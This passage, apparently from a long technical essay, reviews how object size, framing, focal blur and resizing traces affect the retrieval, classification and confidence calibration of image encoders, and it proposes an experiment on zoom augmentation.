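Cropping removed at least 80% of the mistakes for nine of the twelve encoders. Meivar and colleagues therefore conclude that the object-to-image ratio usually matters more than resolution.

CLIP and SigLIP 2 are exceptions for two reasons. They made more mistakes on the blurry crops than most of the others, and framing had reduced their recall less. Cropping raised their recall by 11 and 9 percentage points, compared with 14 to 31 points for the nine encoders above them in the table. Meivar and colleagues suggest that captioned images from the web show the same kind of object at many sizes, which may teach an encoder to recognize objects despite differences in size. This fits SigLIP 2's training, which used mostly whole images, but the encoders also differ in their data, objectives and input sizes. DUSt3R, the third exception, reconstructs 3D scenes from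 photographs and is poor at retrieval even when the objects are the same size.

Cropping can also restore some detail, which complicates the comparison. By the pinhole relation, an object one unit wide spans about 124 pixels of the 512-pixel render at the farthest distance. Shrinking the whole render to fit a 224-pixel encoder input reduces the object to about 54 pixels, while a crop from the original render keeps all 124. Some of the improvement for such encoders may therefore come from recovered detail. ConvNeXt V2-H avoids this problem because it takes 512-pixel inputs, and lost detail still accounts for only 12% of its mistakes. The main conclusion seems sound, though the exact shares for encoders with small inputs are less certain.

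The result also applies only to moderate distances. An object 124 pixels wide still shows plenty of detail. A dog 50 m away spans 2 pixels in a 224-pixel input, so lost detail must matter more there, and reframing cannot restore the dog's eyes or fur.

### The same pixels on larger canvases

Cropping makes the object fill the frame and span more pixels, so the crop test changes both apparent size and the object-to-image ratio. Meivar and colleagues changed only the ratio by using grey canvases. They kept the picture of each object 256 pixels long while widening the canvas from 256 to 1,536 pixels, and DINOv3-L processed each canvas at full size.

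Average similarity to the smallest canvas fell to 0.96 at four times its area, 0.87 at sixteen times, and 0.77 at thirty-six times. The object's pixels never changed, so neither lost detail nor a change in apparent size can explain the fall.

However, the encoder's whole input did change in size, from 256 patches for the smallest canvas to 9,216 for the largest. The largest canvas is also twice as wide as the 768-pixel crops used in DINOv3's high-resolution training phase, so some of the drift could come from an unfamiliar input size. Moving the object around within a canvas of fixed size and adding other grey areas in its place could test this, but the ratio cannot change on a fixed canvas unless the object changes too.

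Their example of a single backpack suggests that apparent size matters too. Its picture at 2.5 units had a similarity below 0.8 to each of the other four, even the one at 2 units, where the backpack is only 1.25 times as wide. On the canvases, a fourfold change in the ratio lowered the average similarity only to 0.96. One backpack is weak evidence, but the gap is large enough that I would not attribute the whole effect of distance to the ratio.

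### Why close-up queries work better

Searches starting from a close-up were more successful than searches starting from a distant view. Meivar and colleagues measured this with the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the right picture comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, 1/3 when it comes third, and so on. DINOv3-L scored 0.715 with the closer picture as the query and 0.668 with the more distant one. All twelve encoders scored higher with the closer picture, by between 0.020 (SigLIP 2-L) and 0.153 (FlexiViT-L).

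The cosine similarity between the two pictures of the object is the same in both directions, so the difference has to come from the other pictures in the gallery. A toy example with embeddings of two numbers shows how. The first number separates dogs from cats, and the second grows with distance.

| Picture | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Near dog | (3, 0) |
| Distant dog | (1, 3) |
| Near cat | (−3, 0) |
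| Distant cat | (−1, 3) |

The two dog pictures have a similarity of 0.32. A search starting from the near dog returns the distant dog, because both cats have negative similarities to the near dog. A search starting from the distant dog returns the distant cat, with a similarity of 0.80, because the distance they share outweighs the difference between a dog and a cat.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but the explanation fits the results. Distant views contain much the same grey background, so their embeddings may lie closer together than those of close-ups.

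### Shrinking pictures and fine-tuning the encoder

Shrinking a query also helped with real photographs. Meivar and colleagues used ILIAS, a collection with 1,232 queries, 4,715 matching photographs and about 100 million others. In 93% of the queries, the object fills more of the image than in the matching photographs, and the median ratio of the areas is 3.25.

Shrinking each query by several amounts, placing the copies on grey canvases and averaging the embeddings raised DINOv3-L's recall at 1 from 55.0% to 58.2%. Also stopping the encoder from using the grey patches raised recall to 59.2%. Five copies with other alterations, such as mirroring and colour changes, raised it only to 55.8%, so most of the gain came from size. For the 85 queries whose object was already smaller than in the matches, shrinking lowered recall by 2.4 points, as expected if it increased the size mismatch.

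Enlarging the objects in the gallery helped more. An object detector proposed boxes in the 1,000 highest-ranked photographs, and the software compared the query with a crop of each box. Recall at 1 rose to 76.0%. Removing the surroundings explains part of this gain. In a related test with boxes drawn by annotators, blocking the surroundings without resizing the object gave about half of the improvement on ILIAS and a third on another collection, INSTRE.

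Meivar and colleagues then trained the encoder itself to handle smaller objects. They kept DINOv3-L's original weights fixed and added a small set of adjustable weights, a method called LoRA. The training had three steps:

1. The original encoder processed a photograph at its normal size.
2. The adjusted encoder processed the same photograph after random shrinking onto a grey canvas, without using the grey patches.
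3. Training pulled the second embedding toward the first and away from the embeddings of other photographs.

One pass through 25,000 unlabelled photographs took about 55 minutes on a single graphics processor. Recall at 1 on ILIAS rose from 55.0% to 60.2%, slightly more than with shrunken queries. Each search needed only one copy of the query, but the whole gallery needs new embeddings because the adjusted encoder's embeddings do not match the original encoder's well.

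This is encouraging evidence for zoom augmentation. The encoder trained on photographs shrunk by software and improved on photographs in which photographers had framed the objects differently. The matching photographs also differed in viewpoint, lighting and background, so the padding did not have to look exactly like a real scene. But most of the objects were probably large enough to show some detail, and the gain of 5.2 points is well short of the 21 points from cropping to the object.

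### From retrieval to classification

Retrieval can get much worse without a large fall in classification accuracy. In the toy example, a classifier that uses only the sign of the first number labels all four pictures correctly. The search fails because cosine similarity depends on both numbers, while a classifier's final layer can learn to ignore numbers that vary with size.

Retrieval is also harder than classification, because it has to pick out one particular backpack from other backpacks, while a classifier only needs to recognise a backpack. A classifier also draws on training images of many sizes, whereas retrieval compares the test image with a single picture. Alcorn and colleagues' network lost only 3 percentage points of accuracy when distance doubled from 4 to 8 units, but ResNet-50 found the right object in only 14.6% of searches after a twofold change of width. Although the objects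 and networks also differed, the gap shows how much the task affects the result.

Retrieval results apply to software that classifies by comparing image embeddings. For example, a system may store one photograph of each product and give a new photograph the label of its nearest match. If all the stored photographs are close-ups, the system has to match a distant product to a photograph in which it appears much larger. CLIP usually compares an image with class descriptions instead, and Meivar and colleagues did not test how object size affects those comparisons.

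### How a classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar size

A classifier can be wrong about an object of unfamiliar size and still be highly confident. It assigns a label to every possible embedding, including those unlike any it produced in training. Training images of dogs and cats determine the boundary between the two labels only near those images' embeddings. Further away, the region for "dog" continues because no training image limits it.

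Suppose the toy classifier converts the first number, s, into its confidence that a picture shows a dog:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

The near dog has s = 3, which gives 95% confidence, and the distant dog has s = 1, which gives 73%. Suppose s partly measures how much dog-like fur is in the picture. A picture of nothing but fur might then have s = 6, which would give 99.8% confidence, higher than for any dog in the training set.

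A 2018 post on the online forum LessWrong gives the example of an image full of shaggy fur that a classifier labels as a dog. The classifier is correct if the fur is a sheepdog's flank, but wrong and very confident if it is a rug. Random resized crop may encourage such mistakes, because small crops of dog photographs often show little except fur and still have the label "dog".

Distance could instead lower confidence along with accuracy, because the evidence for every label may weaken as fur and eyes disappear. But a few brown pixels in a field may look like a typical training image of a deer, and the network could then give a wrong answer with high confidence. Only measurements can show which happens more often.

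### Confidence at different distances

Alcorn and colleagues recorded average confidence along with accuracy in their three-distance test.

| Distance | Accuracy | Average confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 84.2% | 77% | 7 points |
| 6 units | 84.4% | 80% | 4 points |
| 8 units | 81.1% | 76% | 5 points |

On average, the network was slightly underconfident at all three distances, and its confidence fell a little when its accuracy did. But larger errors in opposite directions may cancel out in these averages, so the differences in the table are only a lower bound on the expected calibration error.

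The results for random poses were less reassuring. The network was usually more confident when it was right, with a typical confidence of 0.41, compared with 0.21 when it was wrong. But its mistakes at 70% confidence or more were spread fairly evenly across the range of depths, while its correct answers were concentrated near the camera.

High confidence would be less trustworthy for distant objects if confident correct answers were more concentrated among nearby objects than confident mistakes were. Suppose a network makes 10 confident mistakes on nearby objects and 10 on distant ones, but gives 40 confident correct answers for nearby objects and only 5 for distant ones. Its confident answers are then wrong 20% of the time for nearby objects and 67% of the time for distant ones. The published results don't include these counts. The objects were also turned at random, so distance was not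 the only cause of the mistakes.

Training on unusual poses only partly reduced confident mistakes. Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet, an older network, on ImageNet plus poses of the 30 objects that had caused mistakes, then tested it on random poses of seven new objects. The typical share of pictures it got wrong with more than 70% confidence fell from 48.2% to 33.3%. It still got 89.2% of the pictures wrong, so much of the drop in confident mistakes came from lower confidence rather than better recognition.

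Blurred photographs offer a rough comparison, because blur also removes fine detail. Vasiljevic and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, found that confidence drops on blurred input. Overconfidence can still grow if accuracy drops further. For example, if confidence falls from 80% to 60% while accuracy falls from 75% to 40%, overconfidence grows from 5 points to 20. Blur leaves the object's size and share of the frame unchanged, so it reproduces only one of the effects of distance.

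None of the controlled size tests described here reports calibration error for each object size. Djolonga and colleagues measured accuracy, *PUG* gives an average accuracy over seven sizes, and the retrieval study has no confidence scores for labels. Researchers could run a classifier on the 92,884 existing images in SI-SCORE's size test, save its confidence scores and compute the expected calibration error for each tenth of the size range. Each tenth has roughly 9,300 images.

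### Recalibrating with shrunken copies

A common way to correct confidence after training is temperature scaling. The software divides the network's scores by a number T, the temperature, before it converts them into probabilities. For two labels, this changes the earlier formula to

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−s/T)).

With s = 2, confidence is 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. The label with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Developers choose T using labelled images kept out of training.

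A single temperature T cannot correct the confidence for large and small objects separately. The classifier in the earlier example gives 80% confidence to large and small dogs alike, and T moves all of those answers to the same new confidence, although far more of the answers about large dogs are right. Correcting them separately requires some sign of which answers are less reliable.

Jang, Lee and Weimer (2020), in *Improving Classifier Confidence Using Lossy Label-Invariant Transformations*, obtain such a sign by shrinking the photograph. A dog remains a dog when it becomes smaller, but it is harder to recognise, so a well-calibrated classifier should keep its answer and become less confident. Their method, ReCal, sorts photographs by whether the label changes and whether confidence rises:

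| Label after shrinking | Confidence after shrinking | Calibration on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same or lower | Usually the best of the four groups |
| Same | Higher | Usually second or third |
| Different | Same or lower | Usually second or third |
| Different | Higher | Usually the worst |

Jang and colleagues tried this on ImageNet with ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, using random scale factors between 0.1 and 0.9. Photographs that behaved as expected had the lowest calibration error at about 80% of the scale factors. ReCal chooses a separate temperature for each group, then repeats the process with other alterations until the error stops falling. Its developers report lower calibration error than temperature scaling and several other methods on ImageNet with two networks. ReCal requires extra computation because the network has to process the altered copies as well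 as the original photograph.

The method shows that a network's response to shrinking a photograph helps indicate how far to trust its original answer. Darkening the photographs also produced a best-calibrated group at about 80% of the settings, so this information is not specific to size. Both changes may simply identify photographs close to the boundary between two labels. Jang and colleagues aimed to correct confidence on ordinary photographs, so their grouping results do not establish whether the corrected confidence would be right for distant dogs.

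The assumption behind ReCal may fail for very large objects. If a face fills the frame and is larger than the faces in the training images, shrinking it can bring it closer to their size. A rise in confidence would then be reasonable, but ReCal would put the photograph in a group that usually needs more correction.

### Calibration when test images differ from training images

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested the models' confidence on images that differed from the training set in realistic ways, such as medical scans from a different machine or wildlife photographs from different places. They did not study changes in object size. Wildlife cameras photograph animals at many distances, but an overall score for new places does not separate the effect of distance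 from the effects of scenery and species.

Models that started from large pre-trained encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Averaging the answers of several models also helped. Both approaches are reasonable to try for unfamiliar object sizes, particularly since SI-SCORE showed that more pre-training made accuracy more even across sizes. However, better accuracy at a given size does not guarantee that a model's confidence will match its accuracy.

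For single models, the most effective correction added a small number of unrelated images when choosing the temperature or a similar adjustment. Roschewitz and colleagues used pictures of textures for this. A correction chosen with such pictures might lower confidence when a surface fills the frame, as in the shaggy-fur example, but it might also lower confidence in correct answers about extreme close-ups. The same study found that improving calibration on unfamiliar images often made it worse on familiar ones. A correction that suitably lowers a classifier's confidence about a distant dog could therefore leave it underconfident about a dog at 2.5 m.

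## Focal blur and resizing traces as cues

A close-up differs from an enlarged crop in sharpness as well as perspective. A lens blurs whatever lies outside its plane of focus, and software alters fine detail when it resizes a picture. If either effect correlates with an object's distance or class in the training set, a network can use it as a shortcut.

### Why close-ups have blurred backgrounds

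A pinhole lets through one narrow ray from each point of the scene, so everything in the image is equally sharp. A lens gathers a wide cone of rays from each point and bends them back together. The rays from points at one distance meet on the sensor. Rays from a more distant point meet in front of the sensor and spread out again, so the point becomes a small disc called the blur circle.

Carvalho, Le Saux and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Depth from Defocus*, give the diameter of this disc as

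ε = D × s × |1/f − 1/d_out − 1/s|.

Here f is the focal length, s is the distance from the lens to the sensor, d_out is the distance to the blurred object, and D is the width of the lens opening. D equals the focal length divided by the f-number, so a 50 mm lens at f/2 has an opening of 25 mm. When the photographer focuses on a subject at distance d, the lens moves until 1/s = 1/f − 1/d, and the formula becomes

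ε = D × s × |1/d − 1/d_out|.

Take a background four times as far away as the subject. With the subject at 0.5 m and the background at 2 m, s is 55.6 mm and

ε = 25 × 55.6 × (1/500 − 1/2,000) ≈ 2.1 mm.

With the subject at 10 m and the background at 40 m, s is 50.3 mm and

ε = 25 × 50.3 × (1/10,000 − 1/40,000) ≈ 0.09 mm.

On a sensor 36 mm wide, the first blur circle covers 6% of the picture's width. When the picture is resized to 224 pixels wide, the circle still spans 13 pixels, enough to blur a hedge into a patch of green. The second spans about half a pixel, so the background looks sharp.

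The link between closeness and blur depends on the camera. If every part of this camera were ten times smaller, roughly the size of a phone camera, the blur circle with the subject at 0.5 m would span only about 1 pixel of the 224. A long lens can blur the background even when the subject is farther away. At f/2.8, a 200 mm lens focused on a bird 10 m away, again with the background four times as far, gives a blur circle of 1.1 mm, or 7 pixels. A strongly blurred background therefore suggests that the subject is highly magnified but not necessarily near, and a close-up can still have a sharp background.

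### What digital zoom does to focal blur

Enlarging a photograph enlarges its blur too. To see whether the result looks like a real close-up, one can compare the blur circle with the size of the subject. A subject of real size R has an image of size r = R × s/d on the sensor, and dividing ε by r gives

ε / r = (D / R) × |1 − d/d_out|.

Relative to the subject, the blur depends only on the size of the lens opening and the ratio of the two distances, and cropping changes neither. Focal length affects this relative blur only through the size of the opening.

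The table applies this to the dog from the earlier examples, with ears 15 cm behind its nose and a bush 10 m behind it. The lens has a 25 mm opening and focuses on the nose. Digital zoom starts from the photograph taken at 2.5 m.

| View | Blurred part | Blur circle after moving the camera | Blur circle after digital zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 2,000 pixels wide (0.25 m) | Bush | 98 pixels | 80 pixels |
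| Dog 2,000 pixels wide (0.25 m) | Ears | 38 pixels | 6 pixels |
| Dog 10 pixels wide (50 m) | Bush | 0.1 pixels | 0.4 pixels |

The enlarged crop has about the right blur in the background but not on the dog. In a real close-up, the dog's nose is sharp and its ears are blurred, while the crop is slightly soft all over. In the distant view, neither blur is visible. So focal blur is mainly a problem for simulated close-ups, where it affects the object more than its surroundings.

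### Reading distance from blur

In 2018, Carvalho and colleagues tested whether a network can use focal blur to estimate distance. They took indoor photographs for which a depth sensor had recorded the distance at every pixel. They used these distances to compute the blur that a 15 mm lens at f/2.8 would produce, then added it to the photographs. They trained the same network on 795 sharp or blurred pictures and tested it on 654 others.

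| Test pictures | Typical error (root mean square) | Estimates within a factor of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp throughout | 0.71 m | 65.8% |
| Focus at 2 m | 0.27 m | 96.1% |
| Focus at 4 m | 0.40 m | 92.5% |
| Focus at 8 m | 0.32 m | 95.2% |

Blur alone does not determine an object's distance. When a camera is focused at 2 m, objects at 1.33 m and 4 m have equal blur circles, because 1/1.33 and 1/4 differ from 1/2 by the same amount. An older method that relied on blur placed the foreground and background of one such scene at the same distance. The network did not make this mistake, presumably because it also used perspective and the familiar sizes of furniture.

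Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in these results. They generated the blur from the true distances, so it encoded those distances in the test pictures in a very regular form. They therefore repeated the test with 110 real indoor scenes, photographing each at f/2.8, which blurs the background, and at f/8, which keeps nearly everything sharp. They used 81 scenes for training and 29 for testing. At f/2.8, 80.9% of estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance, compared with 60.2% at f/8. Giving the f/8 network smaller versions of whole pictures, along with more augmentation, raised its score only to 69.6%.

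The test set is small, but real blur clearly carried information that the network could use. However, this network was trained to estimate distance, while training a classifier encourages distance estimation only if it helps predict the label. It could help if, for example, most insects in a training set appear in close-ups with blurred backgrounds and most buses appear in sharp street scenes.

### What resizing does to fine detail

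Resizing leaves subtler evidence than a lens does. *Jointly Resampling and Reconstructing Corrupted Images for Image Classification* (2022) explains that zooming requires pixel values at positions between the original pixels. Software estimates these values by interpolation. Bilinear interpolation averages the nearest pixels and gives closer ones more weight, while bicubic interpolation uses a wider neighbourhood. Both methods are standard in PyTorch and TensorFlow.

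If bilinear interpolation doubles the length of a row of pixels with brightness 0, 100, 0, 100, 0, the new pixels between the first and last originals are 25, 75, 75, 25, 25, 75, 75, 25. The contrast has halved, and brightness no longer alternates with every pixel. Doubling a picture's width and height this way also smooths random sensor noise, reducing it to about 63% of its original strength and making neighbouring pixels more alike. At other zoom factors, the interpolation weights change from pixel to pixel in a repeating cycle, which leaves a faint regular pattern.

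When software shrinks a picture, it has to merge or discard pixels. Averaging each pair in the row 0, 100, 0, 100 gives 50, 50, which is grey. Keeping every second pixel gives 0, 0, which is black. Discarding pixels this way can also turn fine stripes into broad ones that were never in the scene. Averaging also reduces noise. Shrinking a picture twentyfold in both width and height merges 400 pixels into one and cuts independent noise to a twentieth. A dog shrunk this way from 200 pixels to 10 is therefore much less noisy than a dog that spanned 10 pixels in the original photo.

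These changes are examples of processing traces, the pixel patterns that resizing, compression and sharpening leave. Standard training already produces a mixture of these traces. About 13% of random resized crops from a square photograph 500 pixels wide contain fewer pixels than a 224-pixel input needs, so the software enlarges them and shrinks the rest by varying amounts. It shrinks every crop from a photograph 1,000 pixels wide.

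The choice of interpolation method can affect what a network learns. *Increasing the Accuracy of a Neural Network Using Frequency Selective Mesh-to-Grid Resampling* (2022) trains networks with identical random rotations and zoom factors and varies only the interpolation method. This comparison can show which method preserves more useful detail. Because each network's test images go through the same method as its training images, it can't show how a network trained on zoomed images handles images without interpolation traces.

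Cropping also leaves traces, because lens flaws vary across the picture. Corners tend to be darker than the centre, and colours separate slightly toward the edges. Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020), in *Dissecting Image Crops*, trained a network on small patches of photographs to identify which of 16 grid cells each patch came from. It was right about 21% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing, and did best on detailed patches with visible colour fringes. When they trained a larger network to detect cropped photographs, they had to resize every picture to a random width so that size would not reveal the answer, and they needed several other precautions against shortcuts.

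### Which traces remain in an embedding

Networks trained to find traces usually find them, but for classification it matters more whether traces remain in the embeddings of encoders that nobody trained to find them. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) examined 47 encoders with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes weighted sums of the numbers in an embedding, while the encoder stays fixed. If the probe can predict how software resized a picture, the embedding must contain that information in an easily accessible form.

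Of the 47 encoders, 24 had learned from images with captions, 11 from labels, and 12 from images alone. The probes predicted these properties, among others:

| Property | Options | Accuracy by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing | Half size, unchanged, double size | 33% |
| Interpolation | Bilinear, bicubic, Lanczos, box | 25% |
| Sharpening | Three strengths | 33% |
| JPEG compression | Six combinations of settings | 17% |
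| Aperture (f-number) | 17 values from f/1.8 to f/11 | 6% |
| Focal length | 13 values from 4 to 200 mm | 8% |

Ramos and colleagues varied the resizing, interpolation, sharpening and compression of ImageNet photographs and wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, choosing the settings at random so that they had no link to the subject. Encoders trained with captions contained the strongest traces of this processing. On ImageNet, probes on the best of these encoders predicted resizing, sharpening and compression with over 80% accuracy. Interpolation was the hardest to predict, but accuracy with the best encoders was still well above 25%. Encoders trained on images alone generally contained the least information about processing.

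The encoders' high accuracy on resizing may come from visible blur rather than hidden traces. An ordinary ImageNet photograph might be 375 pixels high. At half size it is 188 pixels high, and the encoder's preparation step then enlarges it to 224, leaving it visibly softer than the original. The interpolation test is a better measure of hidden traces because Ramos and colleagues changed each picture's size by at most 20% and used the same change for all four methods.

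Camera settings required a different approach because nobody can change the aperture after taking a photograph. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with their recorded settings and put all of each photographer's pictures in either the training set or the test set. They also covered the central 95% of each picture to stop the probe from predicting the settings from the subject, as it could if most bird photographs came from long lenses. This was enough to prevent the encoders from recognising ImageNet objects. If the 95% refers to area, only a border 3 pixels wide remains of a 224-pixel picture.

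Even from this border, probes predicted camera settings well above chance. Random guessing would identify the camera's manufacturer 11% of the time, but probes on every caption-trained encoder exceeded 20%, and some exceeded 30%. The probes did better when less of the picture was covered, which suggests that subject matter and camera settings are correlated.

Neither the aperture probe nor the focal-length probe directly measures sensitivity to focal blur. A phone at f/1.8 has a tiny lens opening and blurs very little, while a long lens at f/5.6 can blur a great deal. The probes may instead use noise, colour or each manufacturer's sharpening. Testing for blur itself would require photographing the same scene at several apertures with one camera while keeping the brightness constant.

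### How traces change an encoder's answers

A classifier's final layer can ignore traces, just as it can ignore size, so Ramos and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour classifier instead. It predicts each test photograph's label from the labels of the training photographs with the most similar embeddings, using ten for ImageNet and one for iNaturalist.

The experiment compared several ways of processing the training photographs. In the favourable case, only photographs of the correct class were processed in the same way as the test photograph. In the unfavourable case, only photographs of the wrong classes were. If processing did not affect the embeddings, accuracy would be the same in both cases.

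Image processing affected many encoders. Compression had the greatest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while the interpolation method mostly made no significant difference. Caption-trained encoders were again the most sensitive. Processing traces greatly reduced accuracy only when they were correlated with the labels. When Ramos and colleagues assigned the processing at random, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than with uniform processing.

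Both extreme cases are artificial because they require a different training set for every test photograph. Ramos and colleagues ran a more natural test with 730 pairs of photographs they took themselves, capturing each scene with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera. Given a picture from one type of camera, the encoder had to find the matching picture from the other. One encoder's recall fell from nearly perfect to below 85% when the wrong pictures came from the same type of camera as the query.

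This matters for digital zoom in systems that compare embeddings directly. If an enlarged query is compared with enlarged crops in a gallery, their embeddings may be similar partly because the images are all soft. The results on ordinary interpolation are more reassuring, because switching from bilinear to bicubic is unlikely to change many answers.

### Tying traces to classes on purpose

The 2025 study showed that traces remain in embeddings but not how they got there. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) argue that encoders learn to represent traces because traces help predict labels and captions in the training data. They first looked for such links in Re-LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images, about 40 million of which have recorded camera settings. They used software to sort the captions into 6,238 topics and found that the settings differed between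 topics. Football pictures tended to be taken with longer lenses than pictures of plots of land. Aperture differed between pictures of weddings and eyewear, and exposure time differed between pictures of birds and kitchens.

To test whether such links cause the sensitivity, Stojnić and colleagues created them artificially. They defined 22 compression settings and assigned one to each ImageNet class. When preparing the training set, they gave each image its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. Compression carries no information about the class at p = 0%, but at p = 100% a network could use compression alone to narrow 1,000 classes down to about 45.

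They trained a separate ResNet-50 at each of several values of p. As p rose, probes predicted the compression more accurately, and nearest-neighbour answers depended more on how the training photographs had been processed. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs hardly changed when the links were weak but fell when they were strong. When the test photographs had the same links as the training photographs, accuracy rose with p, as one would expect if the networks had learned the shortcut.

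The most relevant result for zoom augmentation is at p = 0, where the probe's accuracy was close to chance and lower than for a network trained on the original ImageNet. The network was trained on all 22 kinds of compression, but its embeddings contained little trace of them because they were useless for predicting the label.

The effect also spread to other traces. When networks were trained with strong links between compression and class, probes could better predict resizing, aperture and the camera's manufacturer from their embeddings. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that these networks had learned to use low-level pixel patterns in general. Probes of successive layers gave results consistent with this. All the networks represented traces strongly in their early layers, but in deeper layers the traces weakened in the network trained on the original ImageNet and kept getting stronger in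 the one trained with strong links.

Stojnić and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 13 resizing factors, from a quarter to four times the original area. Networks were again more sensitive to resizing when it was more strongly linked to class. Standard training later resizes crops to a fixed input size, so this manipulation would mostly change the sharpness of objects, not their apparent size. The result confirms that networks can use resizing traces as a shortcut when the traces predict the label.

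Another variation tied all images of some classes to one setting, rather than some images of every class, and this seemed to have a stronger effect. Zooming only the classes that lack distant views would create a similar pattern.

For camera settings, Stojnić and colleagues could only select images. They drew three subsets of 6.4 million images each from Re-LAION-2B, with stronger, natural and weaker links between settings and topics, and trained encoders on the captions. Encoders trained on the subset with stronger links consistently gave answers that depended more on the camera. Those trained on the subset with weaker links tended to depend on it less, and they recognized ordinary objects best. The evidence for camera settings is somewhat weaker than for compression, because the probes gave less clear results and selecting images this way also changes the mix of topics.

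### Blur, colour jitter and greyscale

Augmentation can make traces less useful. Adding random blur during training noticeably reduced a ResNet-50's sensitivity to processing, but had little effect on its sensitivity to camera settings. Combining blur with colour jitter (random changes of colour and brightness) and occasional conversion to greyscale reduced both sensitivities by a large factor. DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, used the same three augmentations and was among the least sensitive models.

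Stojnić and colleagues also tried to repair encoders that were already trained. They added one linear layer after the encoder, then alternated between training a probe to predict the compression setting and training the layer to make the probe fail while keeping the embedding close to the original. The table shows both remedies on a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet.

| | No remedy | Three augmentations | Added layer | Both |
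|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing probe (guessing: 33.3%) | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Compression probe (guessing: 16.7%) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Aperture probe (guessing: 5.9%) | 11.9% | 11.1% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Effect of resizing on answers | 4.2 points | 1.8 points | 2.3 points | 0.7 points |
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

The fourth row shows the gap in accuracy between the favourable and unfavourable cases. Using both remedies together reduced this gap by five-sixths but lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.7 points. The added layer was trained only on compression, but it also reduced sensitivity to resizing. The aperture probe's results hardly changed, so these remedies don't reliably remove whatever it detects.

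The augmentations raised accuracy from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, and from 44.2% to 45.0% on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially degraded photographs. Colour jitter and greyscale may have helped with drawings for reasons unrelated to traces.

Caption-trained encoders are usually trained without such augmentation. Ramos and colleagues trained one with and without the three augmentations and found that the augmentations greatly reduced both the traces of processing and the effect of those traces on answers. Augmentation probably doesn't fully explain the differences between encoders, since SigLIP is also trained without heavy augmentation but contains relatively little information about compression.

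Random blur also helps with zoom augmentation because it shows the network softened objects at every size, so softness no longer implies that the software has enlarged the picture. But when an object spans only 10 pixels, the blur might erase what little detail is left. A developer could reduce the blur for small objects, but the amount of blur would then depend on size again.

### Whether random zoom can teach a shortcut

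If the software draws the zoom factor at random and ignores the label, then

P(class | zoom factor) = P(class).

The traces of a twofold enlargement are equally common in pictures of dogs and teapots, so they do not predict the class on their own. The result at p = 0 suggests that a network will tend to ignore them. Random zoom may even help, since it disrupts any links between resizing and class in the original photographs.

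The argument has a gap, however, because a trace that is useless on its own can still help in combination with something else. Suppose that every dog in a training set fills 60% of the picture's width and every fox fills 30%. The software shrinks half of the pictures of each class to half their width. An animal that fills 30% can now be a fox at its original size or a shrunken dog, so size alone doesn't distinguish them. But if the picture has traces of shrinking, or a grey border, the animal must be a dog. The network can use the trace to recover the original size, which predicts the class perfectly.

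Real classes overlap in size, so the benefit would be much smaller. Drawing the zoom factor from a continuous range would make the original size harder to recover, and filling the border with varied scenery would remove the most obvious clue. My guess is that networks would make some use of this combination in collections with strong size biases.

Augmentation has produced unintended shortcuts before. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) examined shortcuts in which a classifier relies on particular frequencies, meaning patterns of a certain fineness, instead of whole objects. One augmentation, AugMix, weakened such a shortcut for zebras but strengthened one for container ships. Training on images with altered textures created a new one for Siamese cats. Neither method deliberately treats classes differently, so even a random procedure can interact with what distinguishes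 one class from another.

A second concern is that the network might learn to recognise very small or very large dogs only when resizing traces are present. This could happen if the real photographs in a training set contain only medium-sized dogs, and all the smaller and larger ones come from digital zoom. Every tiny dog in the training set would then have unusually low noise, and every huge dog would look soft. A real distant dog would match the tiny training examples in size but not in noise texture, so the augmentation would help less than tests on zoomed pictures had suggested.

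This is a hypothesis, and the result at p = 0 does not rule it out, because compression in that experiment was independent of object size as well as class. Some evidence counts against its strongest form. DINOv3 got better at retrieving real photographs after Meivar and colleagues fine-tuned it on shrunken ones, so what it learned must have carried over at least partly to pictures without those traces. But the test probably included few tiny objects, and the model had already seen an enormous number of real photographs before the fine-tuning.

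### An experiment that would settle it

Four training sets would be enough to test the hypothesis. They should contain the same objects and the same number of images.

| Training set | Medium sizes | Very small and very large sizes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Real views | None |
| B | Real views | Digital zoom of medium views |
| C | Real views | Real views |
| D | Real views, many with added zoom traces | Digital zoom of medium views |

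In set D, the software adds the traces of zoom to medium-sized objects without changing their size. It can shrink a picture and enlarge it back, which softens it, or shrink a larger original, which reduces noise. The traces then occur at every object size, so they no longer correlate with extreme sizes.

The experimenters would test all four networks on real distant views and real close-ups. If the hypothesis is right, D should do better than B. If B and D do equally badly compared with C, the traces are not the cause, and missing detail, perspective and surroundings are likelier explanations. The experimenters could also add zoom traces to the real test views. Blurring a real close-up removes information, so if it makes B more accurate, B has probably come to depend on softness at that size. They should record confidence too, since a network might stay accurate on pictures without traces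 but become poorly calibrated.

A renderer such as Tang and Jia's could supply exact pairs of real and simulated distances if researchers added realistic camera noise and focal blur. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind. The closest test of resizing traces is by Stojnić and colleagues, but it linked the traces to class rather than object size.

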